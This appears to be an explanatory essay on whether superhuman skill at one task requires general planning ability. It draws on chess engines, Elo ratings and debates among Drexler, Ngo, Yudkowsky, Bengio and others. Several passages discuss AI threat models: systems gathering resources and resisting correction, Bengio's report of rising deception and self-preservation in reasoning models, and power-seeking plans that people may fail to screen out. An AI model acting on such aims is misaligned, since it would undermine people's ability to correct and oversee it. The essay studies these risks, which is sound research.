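# Does narrow superhuman competence require general planning ability?

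## What the question asks

Stockfish is a computer program that plays chess better than any human and can do nothing else. A club player who loses to it in the evening can spend the next morning working out whether to retrain as a nurse, considering what the course costs, what the job pays after five years, and how to cover the rent in between. No coach ever drilled that player in career planning the way coaches drill chess openings. The player seems to have some broad ability to think ahead, and may well use the same ability in chess.

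The question is whether great skill at one task requires general planning ability. The engine is evidence that it doesn't, and the player's case doesn't settle the matter. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about the answer, and some of their disagreement is about words. "Planning" can mean anything from comparing two knight moves to mapping out a life, and it's easy to switch meanings partway through an argument.

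### The terms

*Narrow competence* is high performance on one bounded family of tasks, without matching performance outside it. Stockfish plays only standard chess and a few close variants. According to its release notes, version 19 prints an error message and shuts down when it receives an invalid chess position. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

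They also argue that no sharp line separates narrow from general intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. Humans have gaps too. We cannot sense electrical fields in water, and most of our plans would fail at once in the deep sea. This is a good reason not to ask simply whether a system is narrow. It is a weaker objection to comparing a system's performance on one family of tasks with its performance on everything else, and for Stockfish that gap is about as wide as possible.

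*Superhuman* means better than the best human performers at the task in question. A superhuman chess program, for example, plays better than the strongest living player. The word does not imply skill at other tasks, so a pocket calculator counts as superhuman at arithmetic.

*Planning* is choosing an action by working out the consequences of several possible actions and comparing them. A chess player who can take a pawn or castle is planning if she sees that taking the pawn loses a knight two moves later, and castles for that reason. Another player might castle out of habit, without planning, so an onlooker can't tell from the move alone whether a player planned. *Task-internal planning* is planning that covers only the states and moves of one task, such as positions on a chessboard.

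*Search* is an explicit procedure that generates possible continuations and evaluates them before acting. Suppose an engine has two moves available. After move A, one reply leaves the engine two pawns ahead and another leaves it three pawns behind. After move B, every reply leaves the game level. A good opponent would answer A with the second reply, so A scores −3, B scores 0, and the engine plays B. Stockfish makes such comparisons many moves deep. The Stockfish team reports that it can search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. A neural network, a program whose settings come from training on examples, scores the positions. Stockfish also contained handwritten scoring rules until its developers removed them in version 16.1.

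Much of the later argument depends on a more abstract description of search. In an online conversation in September 2021, the AI researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how closely intelligence is tied to the pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky described a search problem as finding an input that leads to a high-scoring result, where one function gives the result of each input and another scores that result. In chess, the input is a move, the rules and the opponent's replies give the result, and the network supplies the score. The description fits choosing a nursing course equally well, which is one reason to suspect that skill at one kind of search might come with skill at others.

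*General planning ability* is the ability to plan toward many different goals in many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Chess professionals use it when they plan things other than moves, such as which tournaments to enter. Arthur Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* notes that the very top players seldom enter open tournaments. Losing to a much weaker opponent would lower their rating a lot, and they need less preparation for opponents they have often met before. Choosing tournaments this way takes some knowledge of rating rules, calendars and other people's habits, none of which Stockfish can represent.

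A system is *goal-directed* if it tends to bring about a particular outcome in varied circumstances by adjusting its actions to them. Stockfish is strongly goal-directed within a game, because it chooses moves that lead toward a win whatever the opponent plays. It isn't goal-directed outside the game, since a faster computer would make it stronger but it does nothing to get one. Goal-directedness also doesn't require planning. A program could win from every position it met by looking up a stored winning move, without comparing alternatives.

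### Measuring strength: the Elo rating

Chess is a convenient test case because it has a numerical scale of strength, the Elo rating, named after its inventor Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings gives the score that each should expect against the other:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the expected score per game, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players have d = 0, so E = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

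The formula has a simple derivation, given in the University at Buffalo's course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024). A player who wins three games in four against some standard opponent has odds of 3 to 1, and a player who wins two in three against the same opponent has odds of 2 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives the stronger player odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance of winning, when the two meet. If the odds are written as powers of ten, dividing them means subtracting their exponents, so the prediction depends only on the difference between the exponents, which can serve as the players' ratings.

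The number 400 was chosen for convenience. The US Chess Federation already grouped players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo, according to a guess in the notes, wanted a one-class lead to mean a score of about 75%. That score corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, and 3 is 10 to the power 0.477. With the exponent rounded up to 0.5, a 200-point lead multiplies the odds by the square root of 10, and a 400-point lead multiplies them by 10.

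The official table from FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, follows a slightly different curve. It also gives 0.76 for a 200-point lead, but 0.92 for 400 points and 1.00, a certain win, for anything above 735. Rating differences among the top human players are tiny. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen led the world list in December 2026 with 2804 points, 12 ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. A 12-point lead gives an expected score of 0.517, or roughly 52 points out of 100 games.

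An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so a player who has an expected score of 0.5 and draws half the time wins only one game in four. Berg checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or more and found it largely accurate, except that playing white was worth about 35 rating points. Equally rated players in those games drew between 35% and 55% of the time.

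The other trap, which is more serious when comparing people with machines, is that a rating has meaning only within a pool of players who play one another. Chess.com ratings use the same formula as FIDE's but a different scale, and the best ratings in the site's weekly tournament for titled players are in the 3300s, as further notes from the University at Buffalo show. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* cautions that engine ratings are based only on games between computers. Even among engines, ratings vary with the pool. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one chess variant and 3829 in another, while the Computer Chess Index (2026) has it between 3553 and 3665, depending on the time allowed. If we applied the formula to the difference between 3665 and Carlsen's 2804, it would predict a score of 0.993 for the engine, but that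 prediction has very little support because the two ratings come from separate pools.

Handicaps allow a better comparison between engines and humans. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could play evenly against the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. The Computer Chess Index rates version 18 between 225 and 395 points higher than version 11, and both ratings come from that same index. The developers' estimate is not a match result, so the exact margin over the best humans is uncertain, but Stockfish is clearly stronger.

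### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that a great skill "needs planning" may mean any of these:

- (a) The skill uses planning inside the task.
- (b) The skill uses planning that works in any domain.
- (c) Whoever or whatever has the skill pursues goals in the wider world.
- (d) Acquiring or building the skill took general planning, even if exercising it does not.

For Stockfish, (a) is true. The program generates moves, follows out their consequences and compares them, which is planning by definition. But (b) is false, because the procedure works only on chess positions and the scoring network has learned to judge nothing else. Claim (c) is also false, because the engine is goal-directed only within chess. So a system can plan better than any human within one task without having general planning ability or any aims outside that task.

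Claim (d) is harder to settle, because people with general planning ability built Stockfish, although the engine itself has none. Volunteers contributed ideas, code and computing time. The Stockfish team describes training its latest networks on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a network from another engine, Leela. Superhuman skills in general, though, do not seem to need a planner somewhere in their history. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of bats, which interpret sonar signals better than people do. Natural selection produced that skill without planning.

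A human grandmaster gives a different pattern. Grandmasters calculate variations, so (a) holds at least some of the time. They also pursue goals in the wider world, so (c) holds, though their chess may have nothing to do with it. The player, a parent or a coach has to organise years of training, which makes (d) plausible. It is harder to tell whether (b) holds, because grandmasters may or may not use the same ability to calculate a rook ending as they do to plan a career.

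The claims are easy to confuse. In a discussion published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans*, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI that solves scientific problems has "a little goal-oriented mind inside" that reasons backward from a goal of prediction, as human scientists do. A yes would establish (a) for science, but not that the system can plan in other domains or has any goal beyond a good prediction. Those conclusions need a separate argument, even if they seem to follow because science touches so much of the world.

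### What hangs on the answer

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals across the whole world, since such a system could have reasons to gather resources and resist correction whatever its goal. If (b) and (c) are false for valuable tasks, people might build useful systems without broad goal pursuit, which would support proposals for deliberately limited AI. In the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo thought that an AI trained to prove theorems could go far beyond human level without having any goals about real-world outcomes. Yudkowsky answered that people who don't know what theorem-proving draws on will imagine abilities to be more separate than they are. Claim (d) also matters, because humans do the general planning as long as they build the narrow systems, but another AI that builds them may need the planning ability they lack.

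Evidence from chess engines alone cannot settle this question, because chess is an unusually well-defined task. Psychologists have studied human expertise for decades across many more fields, including medicine and firefighting, and there is some reason to expect their findings to apply to machines. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) argues that human experts and trained AI systems both have to pick out the few cues that indicate what to do, and so may arrive at roughly similar solutions.

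Sotala divides expertise into learned patterns and the use of those patterns in mental simulation. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once how to respond. In an unfamiliar rescue, the same firefighter may imagine attaching a harness at various points and judge whether each would put a dangerous strain on the victim. Only the rescue involves planning in the sense defined above. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's estimate that such simulations tend to involve only about three causal factors and six steps. If most expert performance comes from recognition, much skill might exist with little planning of any kind.

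The weakness of this evidence is that every human expert also has a general mind, and nobody can remove it to see whether the skill survives. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same fact, noting that people design cars even though they have no "Car Design Cortex" comparable to their visual cortex.

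## The case that superhuman skill can exist without general planning

Even if Yudkowsky is right that people use one general ability to design cars and do much else, machines could still acquire the same skills some other way. Several researchers argue that they could, but they don't all mean the same thing. Some distinguish having a skill from being able to learn new ones, which bears on claims (b) and (d). Others distinguish knowledge from goals, which bears on (c) but has little bearing on (b).

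### Having a skill and being able to learn one

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from an ambiguity in the word "intelligent". We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories, she could still solve hard engineering problems, and we would still call her intelligent. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance by training a system and then releasing it as fixed software, which does its job without learning more.

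Drexler therefore pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a specific task, such as translating text or designing aircraft. Some of these services develop new ones. The collection could eventually do almost anything, but no single service would need to be a general planner.

Drexler accepts (a), since a route-finding service plans routes, but he denies (b) and (c) for the individual service. In response to (d), he argues that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. Designing a translation program with given hardware in a reasonably short time doesn't require open-ended action in the world, and neither does designing the program that designs it.

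This argument is persuasive for each step but less so for the whole chain, because somebody has to decide which services are worth building, and that is the kind of problem general planning is for. Drexler expects people to guide those decisions with AI advice. If the services took them over, the collection would have general planning even if no one program did. Drexler's view would be weakened if developers found they could automate AI research only with a single system that also planned well in unrelated fields.

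Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, focus more on learning. They want researchers to give up "general intelligence" as a goal and measure how fast a system picks up new skills. Their ideal system could learn to outdo humans at any human task and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They expect it to benefit from a world model, an internal representation that predicts what follows from actions, because this would let it simulate and plan. So although they deny that a finished skill needs (b), their fast learner would have something close to general planning ability. If fast learners produce the specialists, (d) is true.

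### Does training for one task keep a system narrow?

Drexler expects narrow products because extra abilities use up resources. Just as a race car makes a poor bus, an efficient translation program won't be able to guide vehicles, since the extra machinery would use computation without improving any translation. Stronger optimisation should remove more of these extras. But Drexler's argument requires an objective that is bounded in time, space and scope, and that penalises both resource use and unwanted side effects.

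The argument assumes that off-task abilities are unnecessary for the task. If using a general ability were the most efficient way to do one task well, optimisation would keep that ability.

In support of specialisation, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are specialists too, adapted to the tasks that mattered in evolution and unable to see what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen looks superb at chess only compared with other humans, they say, and it isn't especially hard now to write a program that plays far better. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

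That reply is correct but does little to weaken (b). Someone who can plan a career, a siege and a wedding has general planning ability in the relevant sense, even if those are a small share of all computable problems.

The paper also relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well, so a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others. But most possible problems have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. Where problems share structure, a single method can do well on all of them. The paper allows for this when it discusses training one network on several tasks, which helps if the tasks share structure and hurts if they compete for the network's capacity. The theorem doesn't settle whether planning a proof and planning a business have enough in common, which is an empirical question.

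A better argument in the paper concerns how much computation planning requires. Planning problems can be intractable in the worst case, but a system that deals with only a few kinds of environment and goal can exploit their regularities to avoid the worst cases. The paper's main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The authors doubt that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry could match it, unless that AI contained something like a specialist. This exception makes their prediction hard to refute, because any generalist's win could be credited to a specialist inside it. A fair test would give both systems the same computing power. Regular wins by generalists would count against the paper, especially if researchers found that the winners used the same internal machinery for unrelated tasks.

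Drexler's prediction is easier to test. He wrote that abilities far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", and gave theorem-proving in a vision system as an example. Language models are a problem for this prediction because developers train them to predict text, yet they can translate, write code and answer medical questions. After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services. He conceded that language models significantly weaken, but don't destroy, his argument that a unified general system would be more complex to build than a set of services. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought.

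One could defend the original prediction by saying that predicting every kind of text was never a narrow task. Drexler responded that general models can still fill narrow roles, because developers can adapt them to particular jobs with further training and instructions. That may save the services model as a way of organising AI, but it changes the claim. A general model assigned to translation still has its other abilities, so it is not an example of narrow competence.

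### Broad knowledge without goals

Drexler's second argument holds up better now that language models exist. A good translator of chemistry textbooks has to know some chemistry, and a translator of novels has to understand why people act as they do. The best possible translation program might know more about the world than any human, but its job would still be to take in one text, produce another and stop. Knowing how wars start would help it translate a history of a war, but its training would never reward it for starting or preventing one.

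This is an argument against (c). It doesn't show that the program lacks the knowledge that general planning requires, and Drexler says it is an open question how many tasks resemble translation. It would count against him if a program trained only to translate accurately began to distort its translations of many different texts in ways that consistently pushed readers toward some outcome. Drexler later commented that language models show intelligence without goals, but warned that the right prompt can get them to play the role of a system that pursues goals, and so in effect become one.

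Ngo drew a similar distinction for a skill that looks much more like planning. In the 2021 conversation, he imagined training a theorem prover by having one process set problems and another solve them. The prover might well plan its proofs, so (a) could be true. Ngo denied (c) but left (b) fairly open, saying that the system might understand only mathematics or might also understand several other sciences.

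Ngo supported this by comparing evolution with AI training. Human genes pass on very little of what parents know, so each child has to learn about the world afresh, and Ngo thought people would be worse at novel tasks if genes had passed on more. Our ancestors also spent their days surviving, not solving mathematical problems. Developers can train a theorem prover without either condition. Yudkowsky accepted both points but disputed what follows from them. Ngo added that evolution had done very little to optimise brains for science, while it had prepared people for things like taking over a tribe. An AI with Einstein's ability at science should therefore be much easier to build than one with equal ability at seizing power.

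Ngo was willing to suppose that a high enough level of intelligence brings real-world goals with it, but he argued that this level could be far above the human one. A single superhuman system with real-world goals therefore wouldn't refute him. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if developers could not get language models to reason without first training them to act in complex environments. GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, could do some reasoning without such training. Recent AI mathematics is an obvious place to look for evidence against Ngo, which would include strong mathematical systems turning out to need that training, or provers trained purely on mathematics beginning to pursue goals outside it.

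### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the research organisation LawZero, has gone furthest in turning this separation into a design. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues say that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" with high intelligence, very few ways of acting, and no goals. It would develop theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities.

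They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to sort images simply by fitting its data has no goal, but it would gain a preference if its developers gave one category twice the weight of another.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design more formally. Developers would first relabel the training text. A web page that claims the Earth is flat would enter the data as "someone wrote that the Earth is flat", and only things like measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would enter as facts. A network called the Predictor would then learn to estimate how probable any statement is, given all this evidence. It would treat the shape of the Earth as unknown, and could explain the web page with the hypothesis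 that its writer was mistaken. Unlike an ordinary language model, which learns what people tend to say, the Predictor is supposed to learn what is true, including why people say things.

The other main requirement is that training ignores the consequences of the Predictor's answers. The Predictor may forecast what would happen if it gave a certain answer, but its developers must never reward or select a version of it because its answers led to results they liked. Separate software that people can inspect would take any actions, with the Predictor as a check. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and the patch is installed only if the predicted risks are below limits set in advance.

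The safety argument ends in a short inequality:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all the Predictors that training could start from are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The authors expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would take many wrong answers that fit together, or a few enormous errors, and random errors seldom produce either. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards consequences.

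The inequality is a theorem, but the claim that C and R are small rests on assumptions about real networks. The paper proposes checking C by comparing Predictors with similar training error to see whether any information available to the training process, such as the gradients used to adjust the network, predicts which are dangerous. If something does, training could be favouring the dangerous ones by accident. The paper has no finished method for relabelling the text, and its guarantee doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

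Scientist AI is a bet against (c), not (b), and if anything it supports (b). A Predictor with broad knowledge could estimate how likely any action is to achieve any goal, so a user could make a plan by asking it about a thousand actions and choosing the one with the highest probability. The 2025 paper warns that users might turn the system into an agent in roughly this way, perhaps without meaning to. Bengio now intends to do so deliberately. According to Wiblin (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, the first product is meant to be a guardrail for other companies' agents, and the next an agent made by asking the Predictor which actions would achieve a user's goal safely. Even complete success would therefore show only that a system can have nearly everything general planning requires without having aims of its own, not that great skill is possible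 without general planning ability.

Some evidence already seems to count against this separation. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a 2026 talk, Bengio said that researchers see more deception and self-preservation as AI systems get better at reasoning and planning. He blames the way companies train these systems, first to imitate people and then to please them. A defender of (c) could just as well blame the planning ability itself.

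LawZero's experiments could help decide between these explanations. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch by Bengio's method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. If the new models were equally capable and just as deceptive, Bengio's explanation would fail. If they were honest but much less capable, that would suggest the separation reduces capability. LawZero also plans to adapt existing models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. When Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Critics doubt that the approach would be as reliable in practice as in theory, and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

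### What long-range planning is worth

In the GPT-3-era essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that even if someone builds an AI with long-term goals and the ability to plan for them, it may gain less from long-range planning than people suppose. They compare such an AI with the people it would have to compete with, who would have powerful AI tools of their own. They imagine one firm run entirely by AI and another with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and doubt that the first would have much of an advantage.

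Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but over longer periods its advantage shrinks until it does no better than a rule of thumb. If business and politics are similar, extra intelligence should help a lot with designing a bridge but much less with planning a ten-year strategy.

Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors averaged 7.4, about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, top executives would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. But this is weak evidence about machines far outside the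 human range, and part of it supports the opposite view, since executives' average scores rose with company size, from 5.8 in the smallest group of firms to 6.7 in the largest.

Barak and Edelman also argue that systems have trouble learning from rewards that come only after many steps. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. The system reaches the reward in about 60% of ten-step attempts (0.95 to the power 10), but in only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts, so it has very little to learn from. Chess is an unusually easy case because a program can return to a position and try another move. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems mostly on short-term objectives, and see no reason why this training should reliably produce long-term goals. For example, a model trained to predict the next word could accept a few bad predictions at the start and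 then repeat "blah" forever, which would make its later predictions easy. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately.

Barak and Edelman accept (a) and allow that somebody may build a system for which (c) is true, but they deny that only such systems will be powerful. Their position on (b) is less clear, because they count as short-term any product that people can judge on its own merits, including a bridge design or a scientific paper. One reader objected that science depends on long programmes, noting that Richard Hamilton had outlined a route to the Poincaré conjecture well before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. An AI doing engineering might also need to plan across many domains to finish a single design. Barak and Edelman argue for a limit on how far ahead planning is useful, but they say little about how many subjects it covers.

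If AI's lead over people with AI tools stayed the same or grew as tasks became longer and less predictable, that would count against Barak and Edelman. Their point about training already looks weaker than it did. When they wrote, reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but in 2026 Bengio described the abilities of AI agents as rising exponentially. Their point about unpredictability doesn't depend on the training method.

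## The case that strong competence brings general planning with it

Most of these proposals depend on giving a system one ability without related ones, such as skill at proofs without skill at scheming. Yudkowsky thinks this sounds plausible only to people who can't see what the abilities have in common. If he is right, developers who make a system good enough at a hard task will also give it general planning ability (claim (b)), even if they don't want to.

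### The argument step by step

Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to this point again and again over two sessions in September 2021, but Yudkowsky never set it out as a numbered argument. He also asked readers not to present any one remark as his key idea. Put in order, his remarks come to roughly this:

1. Hard problems are searches for a move, a proof or a design whose result scores highly.
2. A hard problem contains many subproblems. A solver could have a separate trick for each, or a few patterns that work on all of them.
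3. Training adjusts a network a little at a time, and will usually come across the shared patterns before it comes across hundreds of separate tricks.
4. Patterns that cover all the subproblems of one hard task also cover much of other hard tasks, so a system trained on one gets most of what it needs for the rest.

Most of the disagreement is about step 4. A pattern could work on every subproblem in chess and be useless for anything else.

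Yudkowsky also uses "search" more broadly than it has been used here so far. He counts a cat catching a mouse as search. The cat may not compare plans at all, but its past failures have adjusted its habits until they reliably end with a caught mouse. That is goal-directed behaviour without planning, so an argument about search in his sense doesn't automatically establish anything about planning.

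Yudkowsky illustrated the last step with cars. Suppose a company wants a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, so it trains the system only on red cars. The system will still be able to drive blue cars, because the patterns for driving the two are so similar. The company could perhaps build a system that refuses to drive blue cars but is still able to.

He was predicting what present methods will produce first, not claiming that the system would ever drive a blue car or want to. He thought a red-only driver was possible, and said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. His claim is therefore more modest but harder to refute, since a narrow system that took great ingenuity to keep narrow would not be evidence against it.

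*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a post from May 2023, describes a stronger version of this argument, in which generality is all or nothing and nobody can have "a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer". Yudkowsky's remarks don't go that far. He immediately agreed when Ngo pointed out that AI already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without search abilities general enough to even try taking over the world.

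### The missing car-design region

Yudkowsky's evidence comes mostly from people. They design cars without a brain region for it, so they must be using abilities that evolved for something else. He suggested chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other members of the tribe. The genes that helped with those tasks also gave us brains that can build nuclear power stations, even though running power stations never helped our ancestors have more children. Other animals never learned to smelt iron, though many would benefit from iron claws.

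Yudkowsky had used the example of the missing brain region years earlier, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many domains. GPT-3 then generalised more widely, and with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued for. A smaller surprise for him came from Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. He would have liked to say that a language model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still fail to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, but Codex had shown that the two abilities are very closely related.

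This is fair evidence that abilities overlap more than Hanson expected, but it doesn't show that they overlap enough for step 4. The evidence from humans also has a gap. A commenter on the published conversation asked whether that evidence could have looked any different. Evolution never selected for proving theorems, so people who prove them must reuse some other ability. A mind that can both prove theorems and manage people is some evidence that the two abilities go together, but it doesn't show that every possible theorem prover must also be able to manage people.

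Ngo disputed what the human case shows on other grounds. In notes that Yudkowsky commented on later that month, the two discussed why humans achieve so much more than chimpanzees. Ngo thought the two species' brains were too similar, and their split too recent, for humans to have acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking. He attributed the human lead to bigger brains, to small changes that make infants attend to language and copy others, and to a rich culture worth copying. He then imagined a species with only a chimpanzee's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, and claimed it would be superhuman at science. Yudkowsky found such a species hard to picture, and Ngo himself called it a pretty weird thought experiment. Still, if Ngo's explanation is right, the human lead is weak evidence for a transferable core of intelligence.

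### From two cars to two professions

The car example is uncontroversial, so it gives little support to the disputed cases. A car's color doesn't affect any step of driving, and a driver that treated blue cars differently would be more complicated than one that didn't. But proving theorems and managing people differ at almost every step. A prover works with fixed rules, can check a finished proof mechanically, and loses only time when an attempt fails. A manager has to guess what other people intend, may wait months to find out whether a decision worked, and can't easily undo a sacking.

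Proving theorems and running a company both involve setting subgoals, trying something, noticing that it failed and trying something else. Yudkowsky pointed out that human mathematicians prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Ngo thought that mathematics nevertheless relies much more on pattern recognition than running a company does, and that running a company takes long-term memory, motivation and consistency over long periods. They could both be right, depending on how much of each skill consists of this shared process and how much is specific to the job. Stockfish carries out part of the process, since it compares the consequences of its options, but it has none of the skills specific to management.

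According to Yudkowsky, a red-car driver needs only "a few alterations" to drive blue cars very well. To test for this kind of transfer, researchers could take a network trained only on mathematics, give it a little practice at running a simulated firm, and compare it with an untrained network after the same practice. If the mathematics-trained network did much better, that would support step 4. The network couldn't be a language model trained on internet text, because that text includes a great deal about management.

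In a follow-up conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to Yudkowsky's warning that abilities look more separate to people who don't know the mechanism behind them. Yudkowsky compared abilities to the hands of a watch, which seem to move for unrelated reasons until someone looks inside and finds that they share a battery and a timing mechanism. But Ngo had already pointed out the opposite bias, that people who don't know how human abilities work will lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that if we knew nothing of eyes, ears and the brain regions that serve them, we would assume much more readily that any thinking creature must both see and hear.

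So ignorance of the mechanism doesn't favour either side, and the shared patterns still need to be identified. Ngo asked Yudkowsky several times what they were. Yudkowsky replied that he had never managed to explain them well, and that people might need to work through exercises first, as some children need to count apples in different orders before they see that the order doesn't matter. He also thought it would be bad for the world if he publicly and correctly listed what AI still lacked. He gave his fullest answer in the follow-up conversation, where he said that deep thinking includes throwing away generalisations that guided one's earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask, all in unfamiliar fields where practice examples are impractical to simulate.

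Those abilities would probably transfer between fields. But a list of what deep thinking involves is not evidence that a system needs deep thinking to become superhuman at a particular task, and Yudkowsky himself partly conceded this.

### The shallow mind

Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. He said people might be able to get the proof from a "shallow mind". This system would memorise an enormous number of fairly simple proof patterns, learned by setting itself problems, and search very deeply through combinations of them. It would never abstract mathematics as deeply as people do, but it might memorise and search enough to find the proof. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

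He added that such a prover would need an outer program to direct its search, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. That program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. A superhuman system with no wider goals could therefore be much easier to build for proving formal theorems than for other kinds of work. In his comments on Ngo's notes, he said he was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before AI became catastrophically dangerous.

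For mathematics, this concedes nearly all of the opposing case. A system could beat the best humans by planning within the task, without being able to plan in other domains or having goals in the wider world. It also means that step 4 is not a general law. If memory and search might solve one very hard problem, then difficulty alone doesn't show that a task needs the patterns that carry over, and Yudkowsky has to make the case task by task.

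Yudkowsky's concession covered only a system that could prove a theorem mildly beyond human reach and would not have to explain it. He did not concede the same about the system Ngo had in mind, which would understand mathematics more deeply than people do.

Yudkowsky didn't extend the concession to science either. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a formal proof. A scientist also forms hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model the world. It may also have to design experiments, which requires planning because it has to search for a setup whose outcome will tell two hypotheses apart. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI which only analysed data it had no part in collecting would fall somewhere between mathematics and active science.

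Ngo thought these were differences of degree. He suggested that an AI trained to run experiments lasting a few hours or days might lose track of its work after a week because nobody had trained its long-term memory. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model that could handle longer text than it was trained on. As he remembered it, its developers trained it on stretches of about 380 tokens, or word fragments, and then found that it could handle about 4,000.

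The two came closest to agreement in the follow-up conversation, where both expected mathematics to be shallower than science. Yudkowsky even considered that a system might be able to do science by thinking "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", or 600,000 shallow thoughts for each deep one. He couldn't rule this out, but it would surprise him very much.

"Shallow" could come to mean "whatever AI turns out to be able to do". If people apply the label only after seeing the results, nothing can count against the argument. Yudkowsky was aware of this problem, and noted that Go had needed less depth than people expected, while shallow methods had not been enough for the last 0.1% of driving conditions. He and Ngo agreed on a rough independent test, which is to give the system a problem slightly unlike its training examples and see whether it fails.

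Ngo also found a place where the argument could be proved wrong. Yudkowsky had usually treated the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein as small on the scale of possible minds. Ngo expected narrow AI to get better at research than people near the bottom of the human range. If it did but could never match the best scientists, its ceiling would have to fall inside that small gap, which would be an odd coincidence. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected the ceiling was below the bottom of the human range. He would be wrong about this if a system did good research and tests showed it was narrow.

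### Powerful plans

Another version of the argument considers only the plans a system produces, whatever happens inside it. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents it as a lightly fictionalised conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. The argument starts with a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each one is to work. Most of the plans that would work involve gathering resources and power, because these help with almost anything. Most ways of gathering them are bad for people, because a plan has to meet many extra conditions to respect complicated human values. Most of the effective plans on the list are therefore dangerous, even before anyone has chosen one or acted on it.

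According to the post, asking an AI for a hundred plans and throwing out the bad ones may not work. People may be unable to tell which plans are bad, and they may have to read a huge number before they reach a good one.

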